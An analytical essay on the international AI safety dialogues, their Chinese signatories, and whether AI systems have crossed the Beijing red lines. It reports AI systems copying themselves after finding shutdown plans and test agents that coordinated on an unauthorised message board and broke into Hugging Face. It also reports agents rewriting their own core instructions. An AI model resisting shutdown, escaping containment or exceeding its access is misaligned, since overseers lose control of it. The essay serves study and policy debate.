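The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised it with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the statement in English and Chinese on 27 May in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The London signatories focused on non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, criminals and lone individuals. AI now lets less skilled people cause harm and increases the harm they can cause. The signatories predicted that on current trends, non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year". They wrote that societies were "nowhere near prepared". Readers can check this prediction in spring 2027, much sooner than the 2023 warning, which concerned the coming decades.

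They expected the biological threat to develop more slowly. In two years, they wrote, AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. The evidence on laboratory work was weaker, but as of mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with "some steps", far short of making a pathogen.

The proposals are more detailed than in earlier years. On cyberattacks, the signatories recommended that:

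- governments and developers jointly set thresholds of cyber capability, above which a model must undergo testing and may face a delayed release
- a "legal compact" back up these thresholds, because voluntary commitments alone are not enough
- developers give trusted defenders early access to the most capable models, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them
- leading AI countries share information about threats with one another.

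On biology, they wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, so that suppliers can spot customers trying to assemble a dangerous pathogen. They proposed graded oversight of AI modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories, with authorities testing high-risk systems early. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They admitted that this would only slow proliferation, but developers can't recall a model once it is public, so later safeguards are of little use. These recommendations would apply to Chinese companies that publish open-weight models as well as American ones.

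In Venice and Shanghai, the signatories proposed an international body to coordinate verification. In London they placed more emphasis on each leading country building its own capacity to evaluate AI. They said the US and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate against the threat but didn't propose a new institution for it. This approach is easier for the two governments to accept, since neither would have to let the other inspect its laboratories.

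The two versions again differ on the stakes, which are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English original but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. This looks like a translation slip, but it gives Chinese and English readers very different estimates of the same disaster. A more important difference is in a footnote defining non-state actors. In English, they include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In Chinese, they are actors without government authorisation. A private hacking company working for a state could therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition, but not under the Chinese one.

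### Why did the subject change?

The Oxford signatories warned about terrorists in 2023, and the London signatories still mentioned loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. But the order of the dangers changed, with the London signatories treating loss of control as a future risk for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

The simplest explanation is that the evidence changed. In 2023, warnings about loss of control were mostly predictions. By 2025 researchers had documented cases of AI deceiving people, and by 2026 attackers were using AI against real targets. In an interview with Transformer that February (*Yoshua Bengio*), Bengio said he believed AI's usefulness to hackers had grown much faster than the ability to detect and block them. He cited a series of cyberattacks in late 2025 in which the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

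Changing evidence explains why the London group chose cyberattacks, but not why they focused on non-state attackers. The group behind Bengio's example was allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state. Chinese scientists could hardly have signed a text that condemned such attacks by name, and American participants might have found it just as awkward to discuss their own government's operations. A warning about terrorists and criminals, who threaten both countries, accuses neither government.

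The organiser, the Safe AI Forum, also looks for this kind of common ground. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* describes research projects the forum offers through a US training programme in AI safety, including work on finding further topics on which China and the West could coordinate. One of the forum's researchers works on building consensus about both loss of control and extreme misuse. I would expect a group seeking US–Chinese agreement to favour a threat from outside both governments, though this doesn't prove that politics decided the London agenda.

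Events since the London dialogue have complicated its order of priorities. On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to the news report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), their letter, which did not come from the dialogues, followed incidents in which AI models had escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. The AI systems themselves were the attackers, which is closer to what scientists feared in 2023 than to the London statement's concern about terrorists and criminals. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that such incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

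### Which Chinese participants signed?

The list of Chinese signatories grew after the first meeting and came to include people from companies and a state institute. The counts below cover people with a post in mainland China or at a Chinese organisation. They come from an unofficial copy of the dialogues' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, so they could be off by a name or two.

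| | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| Chinese signatories | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Xue Lan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zhang most likely signed the Venice statement, although the sources disagree. The unofficial copy omits him, but the organisers' record lists him as a signatory. Futurism also named him as one, and a photo caption in a *New York Times* article by Tobin put him among the scientists who had made the call. The copy's list is probably incomplete, because it also omits Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist whom the organisers list as a signatory.

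Zeng's absence from the Shanghai list is harder to judge. The organisers' record marks only Fu for Shanghai, not even Yao, so the unofficial copy is the only evidence, and Zeng's missing name could be another omission. Even if he didn't sign, he may not have attended. He signed the red-lines call two months later, so there is little reason to think he had changed his mind about limits on AI.

Company signatories have varied between dialogues. Zhang Peng of Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, and his colleague Tang Jie signed in Venice, but nobody from Zhipu is on the Shanghai list. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed only in Beijing, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, signed only in Shanghai. Tian Tian, who runs the AI security company RealAI, signed at both meetings in China. No one from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Tencent is on any of the four lists.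 Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only signatory employed by a leading Western developer.

Location explains some of these changes. In 2024 three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed in Beijing, but nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai a year later. At least seven of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai held posts at institutions in the city. The larger number of Chinese signatories therefore reflects both growing support and whom the hosts could easily invite.

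The most notable newcomers in Shanghai were Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Wei directs its AI institute, and both hold posts in the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. Employees of a state institute have more reason than professors to consider how officials will react, so their signatures suggest that, by 2025, it was acceptable for people in their position to sign a statement about AI undermining human control. The signatures don't show that CAICT or the government endorsed it.

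Attending a dialogue also didn't necessarily mean signing its statement. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent participant in Shanghai but isn't on the list of signatories, although two researchers from his laboratory are. Tsinghua named Yao and Zhang among the London signatories.

### How the Singapore Consensus differs

The Singapore Consensus, which people sometimes group with these statements, is a list of research priorities. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first edition at a conference Singapore hosted in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They included Zeng, several Tsinghua researchers and staff from government AI safety institutes. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) aims to encourage public and private investment in safety research so that the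 research keeps pace with the technology. Its Chinese contributors include Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who also signed the Shanghai statement, and Xiao Yajun of Huawei, which does not appear on the four IDAIS lists. Contributors agree that certain questions deserve study and funding, which is easier for a company or government to support than a red line because it doesn't require anyone to stop building anything.

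## What are the Beijing red lines, and has any AI system crossed them?

The Beijing statement of March 2024 lists five things that no AI system should do or, in some cases, even be able to do. AI systems have already crossed three of these lines on a strict reading, which counts anything the wording could cover, including abilities shown only in tests. The public evidence doesn't show that any system has crossed a line on a loose reading, which counts only the harm the signatories evidently feared.

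### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories called their list of red lines non-exhaustive and planned to add to it at later meetings.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, the line on power seeking forbids an action, and the line on weapons forbids an effect on what people can do. Testers can find an ability before anyone gets hurt, but they may notice an action or an effect only afterwards. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), blurred this difference by describing a ban on systems that "can" seek power. That is much wider than what the scientists signed, since almost any capable AI agent could take some action to gain influence.

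The red line on **autonomous replication or improvement** forbids AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers exact copies and also new AI systems that are at least as capable. The word "and" is the most open to dispute. If people must both approve and assist, a system crosses the line as soon as it can copy itself unaided, even if somebody told it to. If the signatories only meant to rule out unauthorized copying, copying on instruction is acceptable. A test would have to measure whether a system can produce a working, independent copy without help. Improvement is harder to test, because testers would have to separate the system's contribution to its successor from that of the human researchers.

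Under the **power seeking** red line, no AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent that rents more computing time to finish a job gains a little power, and its owner may approve. The signatories didn't explain how much is too much. Testers would need to determine what access and resources a task required and check whether the system had acquired more. They would also have to judge whether the system sought power or gained it as a side effect, which they can't observe directly.

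**Assisting weapon development.** The signatories ruled out systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", and systems that breach the conventions on biological or chemical weapons. Whether a system crosses the first line depends on the actor, because one that helps a graduate student a great deal may add nothing to a state weapons programme. The word "design" also leaves out building or delivering a weapon, although the two conventions cover some of this for biological and chemical weapons. A proper test would compare what people can do with and without the AI. Testing the AI's own knowledge is cheaper and safer, but it doesn't show that a person could use that knowledge.

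**Cyberattacks.** A system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A criminal's use of AI as a tool doesn't cross this line, so the line doesn't cover much of what worried the London signatories two years later. The Beijing signatories gave no figure for "serious" losses. Testers can measure whether a system completes an attack on a realistic target, but they can only estimate how much damage it would do outside the test.

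**Deception.** A system must not be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. This doesn't cover an AI that lies to a customer about a price, and the word "consistently" also excludes a single successful lie about a dangerous ability. This is the hardest line to test, because a system that deceives well enough to cross it could also pass the tests for all five. Testers need evidence that the system can't influence, such as independent records of what it did.

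The World Economic Forum (2025) separates red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave, and it links the Beijing statement to the second kind. Most of the statement's red lines fit there, but the one on weapons concerns both, because it also depends on a person wanting the weapon.

### How the signatories wanted to enforce the lines

The signatories proposed measures for governments, developers and researchers. They wanted governments to immediately require registration of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would let governments see the most advanced AI in their countries and stop people from distributing or running dangerous models. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and international auditors would check whether each country's rules met the standard. Countries whose rules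 fell short would lose access to global markets, an idea that the Venice signatories later took up. The Beijing signatories also wanted multilateral institutions that could enforce the red lines and share the benefits of AI widely.

Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that a system won't cross a line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Nobody can yet supply a mathematical proof for a frontier model, so in practice developers depend on tests. The signatories therefore wanted researchers to work out how to test for each line before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing it. They also wanted more exchanges between researchers in different countries and repeated the Oxford demand that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety.

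Governments have adopted only weaker versions of some of these proposals. The Center for AI Safety newsletter described an American framework, reported in August 2026, under which companies can voluntarily submit frontier models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The reviewers look at cyber capabilities, one of the five subjects on the Beijing list. The framework at first exempted open-weight models.

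### Can AI systems already copy themselves?

Nine months after the Beijing meeting, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the replication line. One of them, Pan Xudong, later signed the Shanghai statement. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested systems built on two widely used open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They told each system to copy itself and then left it alone. The system built on Alibaba's model produced a live, separate copy in nine of ten trials, and the one built on Meta's did so in five of ten. Neither system refused in any trial.

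The Fudan team's self-replication result was surprising because OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for their own, more capable models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap partly to the software that connects a model to a computer's tools. OpenAI and Google had not published enough detail about their versions of this software for others to reproduce the tests. The two companies had also mostly tested component skills, while the Fudan team tested the whole task.

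In this larger study, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 percent at that size to 70 percent at 123 billion parameters.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results amount to a crossed line:

- In the main experiments, people had told the systems to copy themselves, so there was explicit human approval.
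- The systems had their own files at hand and access to a suitable machine. An AI that escaped in earnest would have to find computers, pay for or steal their use, and avoid being noticed.
- Ten trials per system is a small sample. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent.
- Pan and colleagues went well beyond their evidence in 2024 when they warned of AI systems forming a species and colluding against humans.

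The sample size matters least, because one success is enough to show that a system has an ability. Whether the system was instructed to copy itself matters more, and the 2025 study only partly resolves this. Pan and colleagues reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people planned to shut it down and copied itself to another machine without explicit instructions. The study showed that this can happen but did not establish how often it would in ordinary use.

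On a strict reading, AI systems had crossed the replication line by December 2024 at the latest because they could copy themselves without human assistance, but a looser reading would not count copying done in a controlled experiment.

A further problem is that the Fudan team tested open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. A closed model, such as OpenAI's, runs on its developer's servers, so it would have to obtain its own weights before it could copy itself. The team chose open models because a copied program that still calls a developer's servers isn't independent, and it stops working if the company turns them off.

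### What did later tests find?

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with its own red lines and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a system is approaching a red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had proposed yellow lines the previous December, with only basic testing for models below them and much stronger safeguards for models above them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), one of the framework's biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This is arguably stricter than the Beijing wording because it omits the word "substantially".

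Shanghai AI Lab then tested 18 models against these thresholds in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Under the framework, a model in the green zone is fit for routine release with monitoring, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a developer should stop developing or releasing one in the red zone. No model reached the red zone. The table matches the results with the Beijing list.

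| Beijing red line | Nearest area in the Shanghai tests | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Power seeking | None | No test |
| Weapon development | Biological and chemical risks | Researchers couldn't rule out yellow for most models |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | No model over the yellow line |
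| Deception | Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |

The laboratory also tested for "uncontrolled AI R&D" and found no model over the yellow line. The researchers were looking for models that appear to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. They did not measure whether a model could build a better one, so despite its name, the test does not cover the part of the replication red line that concerns improvement.

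Pan and colleagues at Fudan had concluded that much weaker models had already crossed the red line for replication. The two groups disagree mostly about what counts as crossing it. The Fudan team asked whether a system could copy itself when told to, while the Shanghai researchers asked whether it would do so without being told to, and how far it would go. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know both.

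*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an updated report from the same laboratory, used a harsher replication test. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is a co-author. The researchers told AI agents to keep a service running while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down, but did not tell them to copy anything. In 18 of 21 model configurations, the agent launched at least one more instance of the service in some trials. Only seven configurations ever completed the full task of moving the service to a separate deployment that the process wasn't shutting down. The best performer, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this in 70 percent of trials.

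This is closer to what the Beijing signatories feared, because nobody had explicitly approved the copying. But restarting a failing service is ordinary work for a system administrator, and the researchers had told the agents to take "appropriate measures". Copying a service that runs on Claude also doesn't copy Claude itself, since Anthropic keeps the weights. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't cover the most advanced models of 2026.

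Liu and colleagues let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, read posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents running on the more capable models rewrote the files that contained their own core instructions. When the researchers gave one of these rewritten files to four models, malicious instructions hidden on web pages succeeded less often against all four. For one model, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. On a strict reading, an agent that makes itself harder to hack without anyone's approval has crossed the Beijing red line on self-improvement, though the signatories probably had more dramatic changes in mind.

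The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers other lines on the list. Its researchers found that:

- in cybersecurity, models went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some expert-level tasks in 2025, the kind that usually require ten years of experience
- in biology and chemistry, models outperform PhD-level experts, as the London signatories also noted for biology
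- models complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023.

The AI Security Institute also tracks how well models copy themselves across computers, but it calls the test tasks "simplified", so even a high score would not show that a model could escape and survive. The biology and chemistry results are the most directly relevant to a Beijing red line, the one on weapons. They make it hard to claim that today's models give nobody substantial help, but they measure the AI's skill, not what a person achieves with it. On a strict reading, the weapons line may already have been crossed, but the evidence is inconclusive.

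Concordia AI's monitoring suggests that AI systems are getting closer to the red lines. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index for loss of control rose by 50 percent in a year, more than the indices for cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. The indices for the GPT and Claude models stayed consistently low. In August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". A threshold on a risk index isn't a red line, so this is a warning but doesn't prove that any model has crossed one.

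In November 2026 Concordia AI worked with Z.ai, two of whose leaders have signed calls for limits on AI, to extend the Chinese thresholds to open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adopts the red and yellow lines from a second version of the Shanghai framework. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in it that safety measures should start at lower thresholds for open-weight models, because developers can't monitor, restrict or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

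But Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The Fudan studies are at least some evidence that it does, since only an open-weight model can copy itself without first stealing anything. Tse and colleagues plan to add loss of control if future evidence shows that open release increases the risk.

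### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, OpenAI found that the attackers were likely its own AI agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing. It explained this in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that August. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

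On a strict reading, the agents crossed the cyberattack line. It forbids AI systems from being able to carry out a seriously harmful attack autonomously, and these agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that nobody had told them to attack. Software developers around the world download files from Hugging Face, so agents with that kind of access could plausibly have caused serious losses if they had had a different goal. People started the test, but the attack still counts as autonomous because they did not choose this target.

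On a loose reading, the line is crossed only if an attack actually results in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A break-in alone doesn't establish such harm, so on this reading the agents didn't cross the line. They fell short only in the amount of damage, since the attack was real, took place outside the laboratory and was against everybody's wishes. Yann LeCun's argument that such incidents are engineering failures may explain why the agents got out, but it doesn't change what they were able to do afterwards.

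Whether the agents crossed the power-seeking line also depends on how it is read. They gained access to another company's systems, which went beyond what their task allowed, and "unduly" is a fair word for that. But if METR is right about their purpose, they were trying to understand a test better, not to gain lasting influence over anyone, so on a loose reading they did not cross this line either.

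The deception red line was not crossed on either reading. OpenAI evidently misunderstood what its agents were capable of, and it took until 20 July to connect them to an attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. But failing to notice something is different from being deceived about it, and a single episode does not meet the red line's condition that the deception happen "consistently".

### Do laboratories that let AI write their code cross a line?

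In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Some of this code helps Anthropic build the next Claude, and the Beijing red line on replication covers creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Whether Claude has crossed that line therefore depends on whether it is improving itself without human approval and assistance.

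On a loose reading, Claude has clearly not crossed the red line on self-improvement, because Anthropic's staff decide to build a new model and use Claude as a tool to do it, which is very different from an AI improving itself in secret.

The strict reading is harder to apply, because "explicit human approval" could mean approval of the whole project or of every change. If it means every change, the share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence, since a person could check all of it or hardly any. How much Claude speeds up the work is better evidence. Anthropic's threshold for concern is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI assistance. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it had not reached this threshold but was less confident of that than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. An AI that could improve itself without people would presumably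 have pushed the pace well past double, so Claude has probably not crossed the line on a strict reading either.

Zeng has proposed a limit that fits this case better than anything on the Beijing list. His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, set "human redlines" next to the AI ones and include "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control". A company could break that rule by approving more code than its staff can read, even if its AI did nothing forbidden.

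According to a summary on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic's confidence is lower because its most concrete tests have begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer register improvements in its models. Anthropic still rates the overall risk from automated research as low. But the signatories of the Beijing statement wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that a system won't cross a line, and a developer can't do that with such tests.

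## Do the signatories believe what they signed, and what does signing cost them?

Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao very probably believe what they signed. Both have repeated the warnings in their own words, in China and abroad, and argue from their own fields. Xue Lan seems to worry about losing control of AI, but he talks far more about institutions than about extinction. Zhang Ya-Qin is the hardest to judge. He has signed more of the public texts than the others, but his recent remarks to a Chinese audience were mostly optimistic. None of the four is known to have suffered in China for signing, so the signatures alone are weak evidence of what they believe.

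### Yao on AI that deceives

In June 2025 Yao warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people" and asked for attention to existential risks, in remarks MIRI quotes from the *South China Morning Post*. A month later he signed the Shanghai statement on the same subject. He had already made this point himself, whereas people who sign a negotiated text sometimes accept a sentence that somebody else wanted.

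He explained his concern more fully in an interview that July with Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Jin (2025) reported in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that Yao thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, was arriving faster than expected. He worried that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program always sorts a list correctly, but nobody can prove anything similar about a large language model. Yao made his name in the theory of computation, where such proofs are standard, so he didn't need to borrow this argument from Western colleagues.

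Yao was more cautious about loss of control, attributing to "several experts" the view that people may struggle to control AI that is smarter than they are. He also expected people everywhere to live better if the world manages AI safety well. This is milder than his 2024 remark that "we are going to be eliminated" if we do nothing, but both times he thought the outcome depended on what people do.

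### Zeng on ants and superintelligence

Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction because nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind. He said finding one might take decades. The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published his speech the next day, so he was not saying this only to foreigners.

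In a March 2024 interview, Zeng compared humans beside a superintelligence to ants beside humans. He attributed the more alarming claim, that such a system would compete with people for resources, to "many people". Zeng himself argues that if people treat weaker animals badly, an AI that learns from people will have no better example to follow. He therefore wants humans to become more humane, and he thinks a superintelligence could turn out to be "super altruistic".

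He defended this view in April 2026, when the US senator Bernie Sanders questioned him on a panel about AI risk. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng disagreed with a fellow panellist, the Montreal AI researcher David Krueger, who was more pessimistic about the future. Zeng said he was not against powerful AI but thought the current design was wrong. That is consistent with the superintelligence statement, which calls for a conditional prohibition.

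Some of Zeng's arguments are weaker than his conclusions. His institute built a test, ForesightSafety Bench, that sorts threats from AI into 94 classes. He told Sanders that every class has a counterpart in human behaviour, and concluded that AI learns its dangerous conduct from human data. But it's easy to find a human parallel for almost any behaviour after the fact, and there is no close parallel for an AI that copies itself across servers to avoid being shut down.

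Zeng also cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved limits on what mathematics and computers can decide, to argue that a provably 100 percent safe AI may be impossible. Their results rule out a general method for verifying every possible program, but researchers could still prove particular facts about a particular system. Zeng's advice to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful doesn't depend on this argument.

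### Xue in Washington and in *People's Daily*

Zeng and Xue joined the Sanders panel, held in Washington on the evening of 29 April 2026, over the internet, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported. The other speakers were Krueger and Max Tegmark. Sanders first asked whether Geoffrey Hinton exaggerated when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and whether Yao exaggerated when he spoke of existential risks. Zeng replied "Well, I should agree" and moved on to superintelligence, so he accepted the worry without endorsing the number. None of the four Chinese signatories appears to have published a probability of his own.

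Zeng then described the superintelligence statement as coming from people on the panel, "like Max, Professor Lan Xue, and me, all together". This is the best evidence so far that both Zeng and Xue signed, though Zeng was speaking loosely in his second language and Xue neither confirmed nor corrected him.

If Xue did sign, he didn't mention it. When Sanders asked him whether the world had come together effectively against the threat from AI, Xue said the efforts were fragmented because the risks are uncertain, technology changes faster than governance, and rivalry between the major AI countries gets in the way. He described Chinese regulation as a learning process that still has "weaknesses and problems". The scenario he called frightening was a few countries and companies owning the most powerful AI while everyone else has nothing.

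Xue's institute at Tsinghua then publicised the event in English as a joint warning about "potential existential AI risks", in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), whose headline was more alarming than anything Xue said. A week later it published its own version of his answers, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), which was slightly more positive. In Pekingnology's transcript, Xue calls AI a change that people must learn to "cope with", but in the institute's version they must learn to "embrace" it. The institute may simply have posted his prepared notes.

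Xue was blunter in Chinese. In an interview with *People's Daily* at the end of July 2026, translated by Pekingnology, he divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and disruption of society. He called loss of control the most concerning and thought it had already begun to emerge. He mentioned a growing concern that the most advanced models may have entered a dangerous phase, and said more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he didn't answer directly. He described AI that repeatedly improves itself without human engineers and said this stage "must be avoided".

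If Xue were using frightening language only to impress foreigners, we would expect it to be stronger abroad than at home. But Xi Jinping had called for measures against loss of control earlier that month, at the Shanghai conference that Xue and the interviewer were discussing. By then it was safe, and possibly useful, to express this worry in the Party's newspaper. Xue's point about AI improving itself is more specific than Xi's remarks and looks more like Xue's own opinion.

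The diplomatic part of his message did change with the audience. In April he told Americans that the two countries should work together on safety and that it was inaccurate to say they were in an AI race. In July he praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and saw little reason to expect more from the United States for now.

### Zhang's optimism

At the first dialogue, in 2023, Zhang said it was "crucial for governments and AI corporations to invest heavily" in safety research on frontier AI. He sounded very different in an interview with a Chinese business channel, summarised in March by the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing. He was optimistic that in about ten years people might work only two days a week without losing pay, and predicted that robots could outnumber humans by around 2035. He compared AI to the steam engine, which freed people from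 physical limits. He said governance, ethics and human choices would shape how people use AI, but the summary doesn't mention catastrophe.

The summary may have left out Zhang's warnings, and an optimist can still consistently sign the extinction statement. If Zhang thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, he can reasonably expect a good future and still want governments to treat the risk as a priority, since a 1 percent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But no one has reported him giving such a figure, so this is only a charitable guess.

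Zhang's persistence is better evidence that he believes what he signed. He was still taking part in the dialogues in April 2026, and his institute, Tsinghua AIR, let Chinese readers see what he had signed in London. But the next item on the institute's news page has a headline about the limitless possibilities of agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The London signatories had warned that capable agents make the risks worse.

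### What have they put into safety besides their names?

Zeng has put in the most effort. He runs a safety institute and a superalignment laboratory, and the institute produced the test with 94 classes. Xue told Sanders that he had helped organise a group of Chinese AI companies to sign updated safety commitments at the Shanghai conference in 2025. Those commitments are voluntary, but getting competitors to agree on them takes more effort than signing a letter.

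Yao and Zhang have mostly contributed their time as conveners, although Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute also helped with the 2025 dialogue. Their main institutions were founded to advance AI, and neither appears to publish how much of its budget goes to safety. The one-third target they set applies to leading developers, not university institutes, so they aren't breaking a promise, but meeting it would be a convincing sign of commitment.

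Yao's position is the most awkward, because he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence and also heads Tsinghua's College of AI, which aims for major breakthroughs in the foundations of the field. Noema's editor, Nathan Gardels, wrote there that the dialogues gave him hope because "disinterested scientists" were speaking out against companies with profits at stake. Yao and Zhang aren't disinterested in the usual sense, since former students of Yao's run AI companies and Zhang sits on several corporate boards.

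Yao can defend himself fairly well. The statement would prohibit only superintelligence, so most research at his college could continue, though nobody can tell in advance which breakthroughs will bring superintelligence closer. He might also think that stopping alone would achieve nothing while other laboratories carried on, just as someone can support higher taxes for everybody without sending the government extra money. Under that second defence, his signature requires nothing of him until governments agree on a prohibition.

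### Prestige, funding and diplomacy

Yao, Zeng and Xue don't behave as if they mainly wanted prestige abroad. If they did, they would issue most of their warnings in English, next to famous foreigners, and say little at home. But Yao gave his reasons to a Chinese business outlet, and Zeng and Xue have both discussed the dangers with interviewers from *People's Daily*. Yao also won the Turing Award long before he signed anything, so he had little prestige left to gain. Zhang's behavior fits that motive better, although a few interviews are too small a sample to settle the question.

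Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay about three other Chinese scientists, supports the view that such warnings aren't meant to deceive foreigners. Most of the warnings it cites are in Chinese, on local platforms, and many come from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences. But the essay also suggests that some experts may speak up to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and that this is more likely when their engagement is recent and thin.

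Warning about AI risk can also bring rewards in China. Singer and colleagues found that the launch of CnAISDA, whose leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu, increased its members' political capital. But the signatories could benefit from their warnings and still believe them.

Funding is a stronger rival explanation for Zeng than for the others. If he were after money, he would probably recommend the kind of research his own laboratories do, and to some extent he does. He works on brain-inspired AI, and he told Sanders that AI needs real understanding, empathy and moral intuition, which current systems lack. But a sincere researcher would also tend to work on the solution he believes in, so Zeng's recommendation fits sincerity and a desire for funding equally well.

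Yao mixed a warning with promotion in his July 2025 interview, saying that the advantages of Shanghai, where he had an institute, could make it one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. But someone who cared mainly about money for AI research would have good reason not to sign a call for a prohibition.

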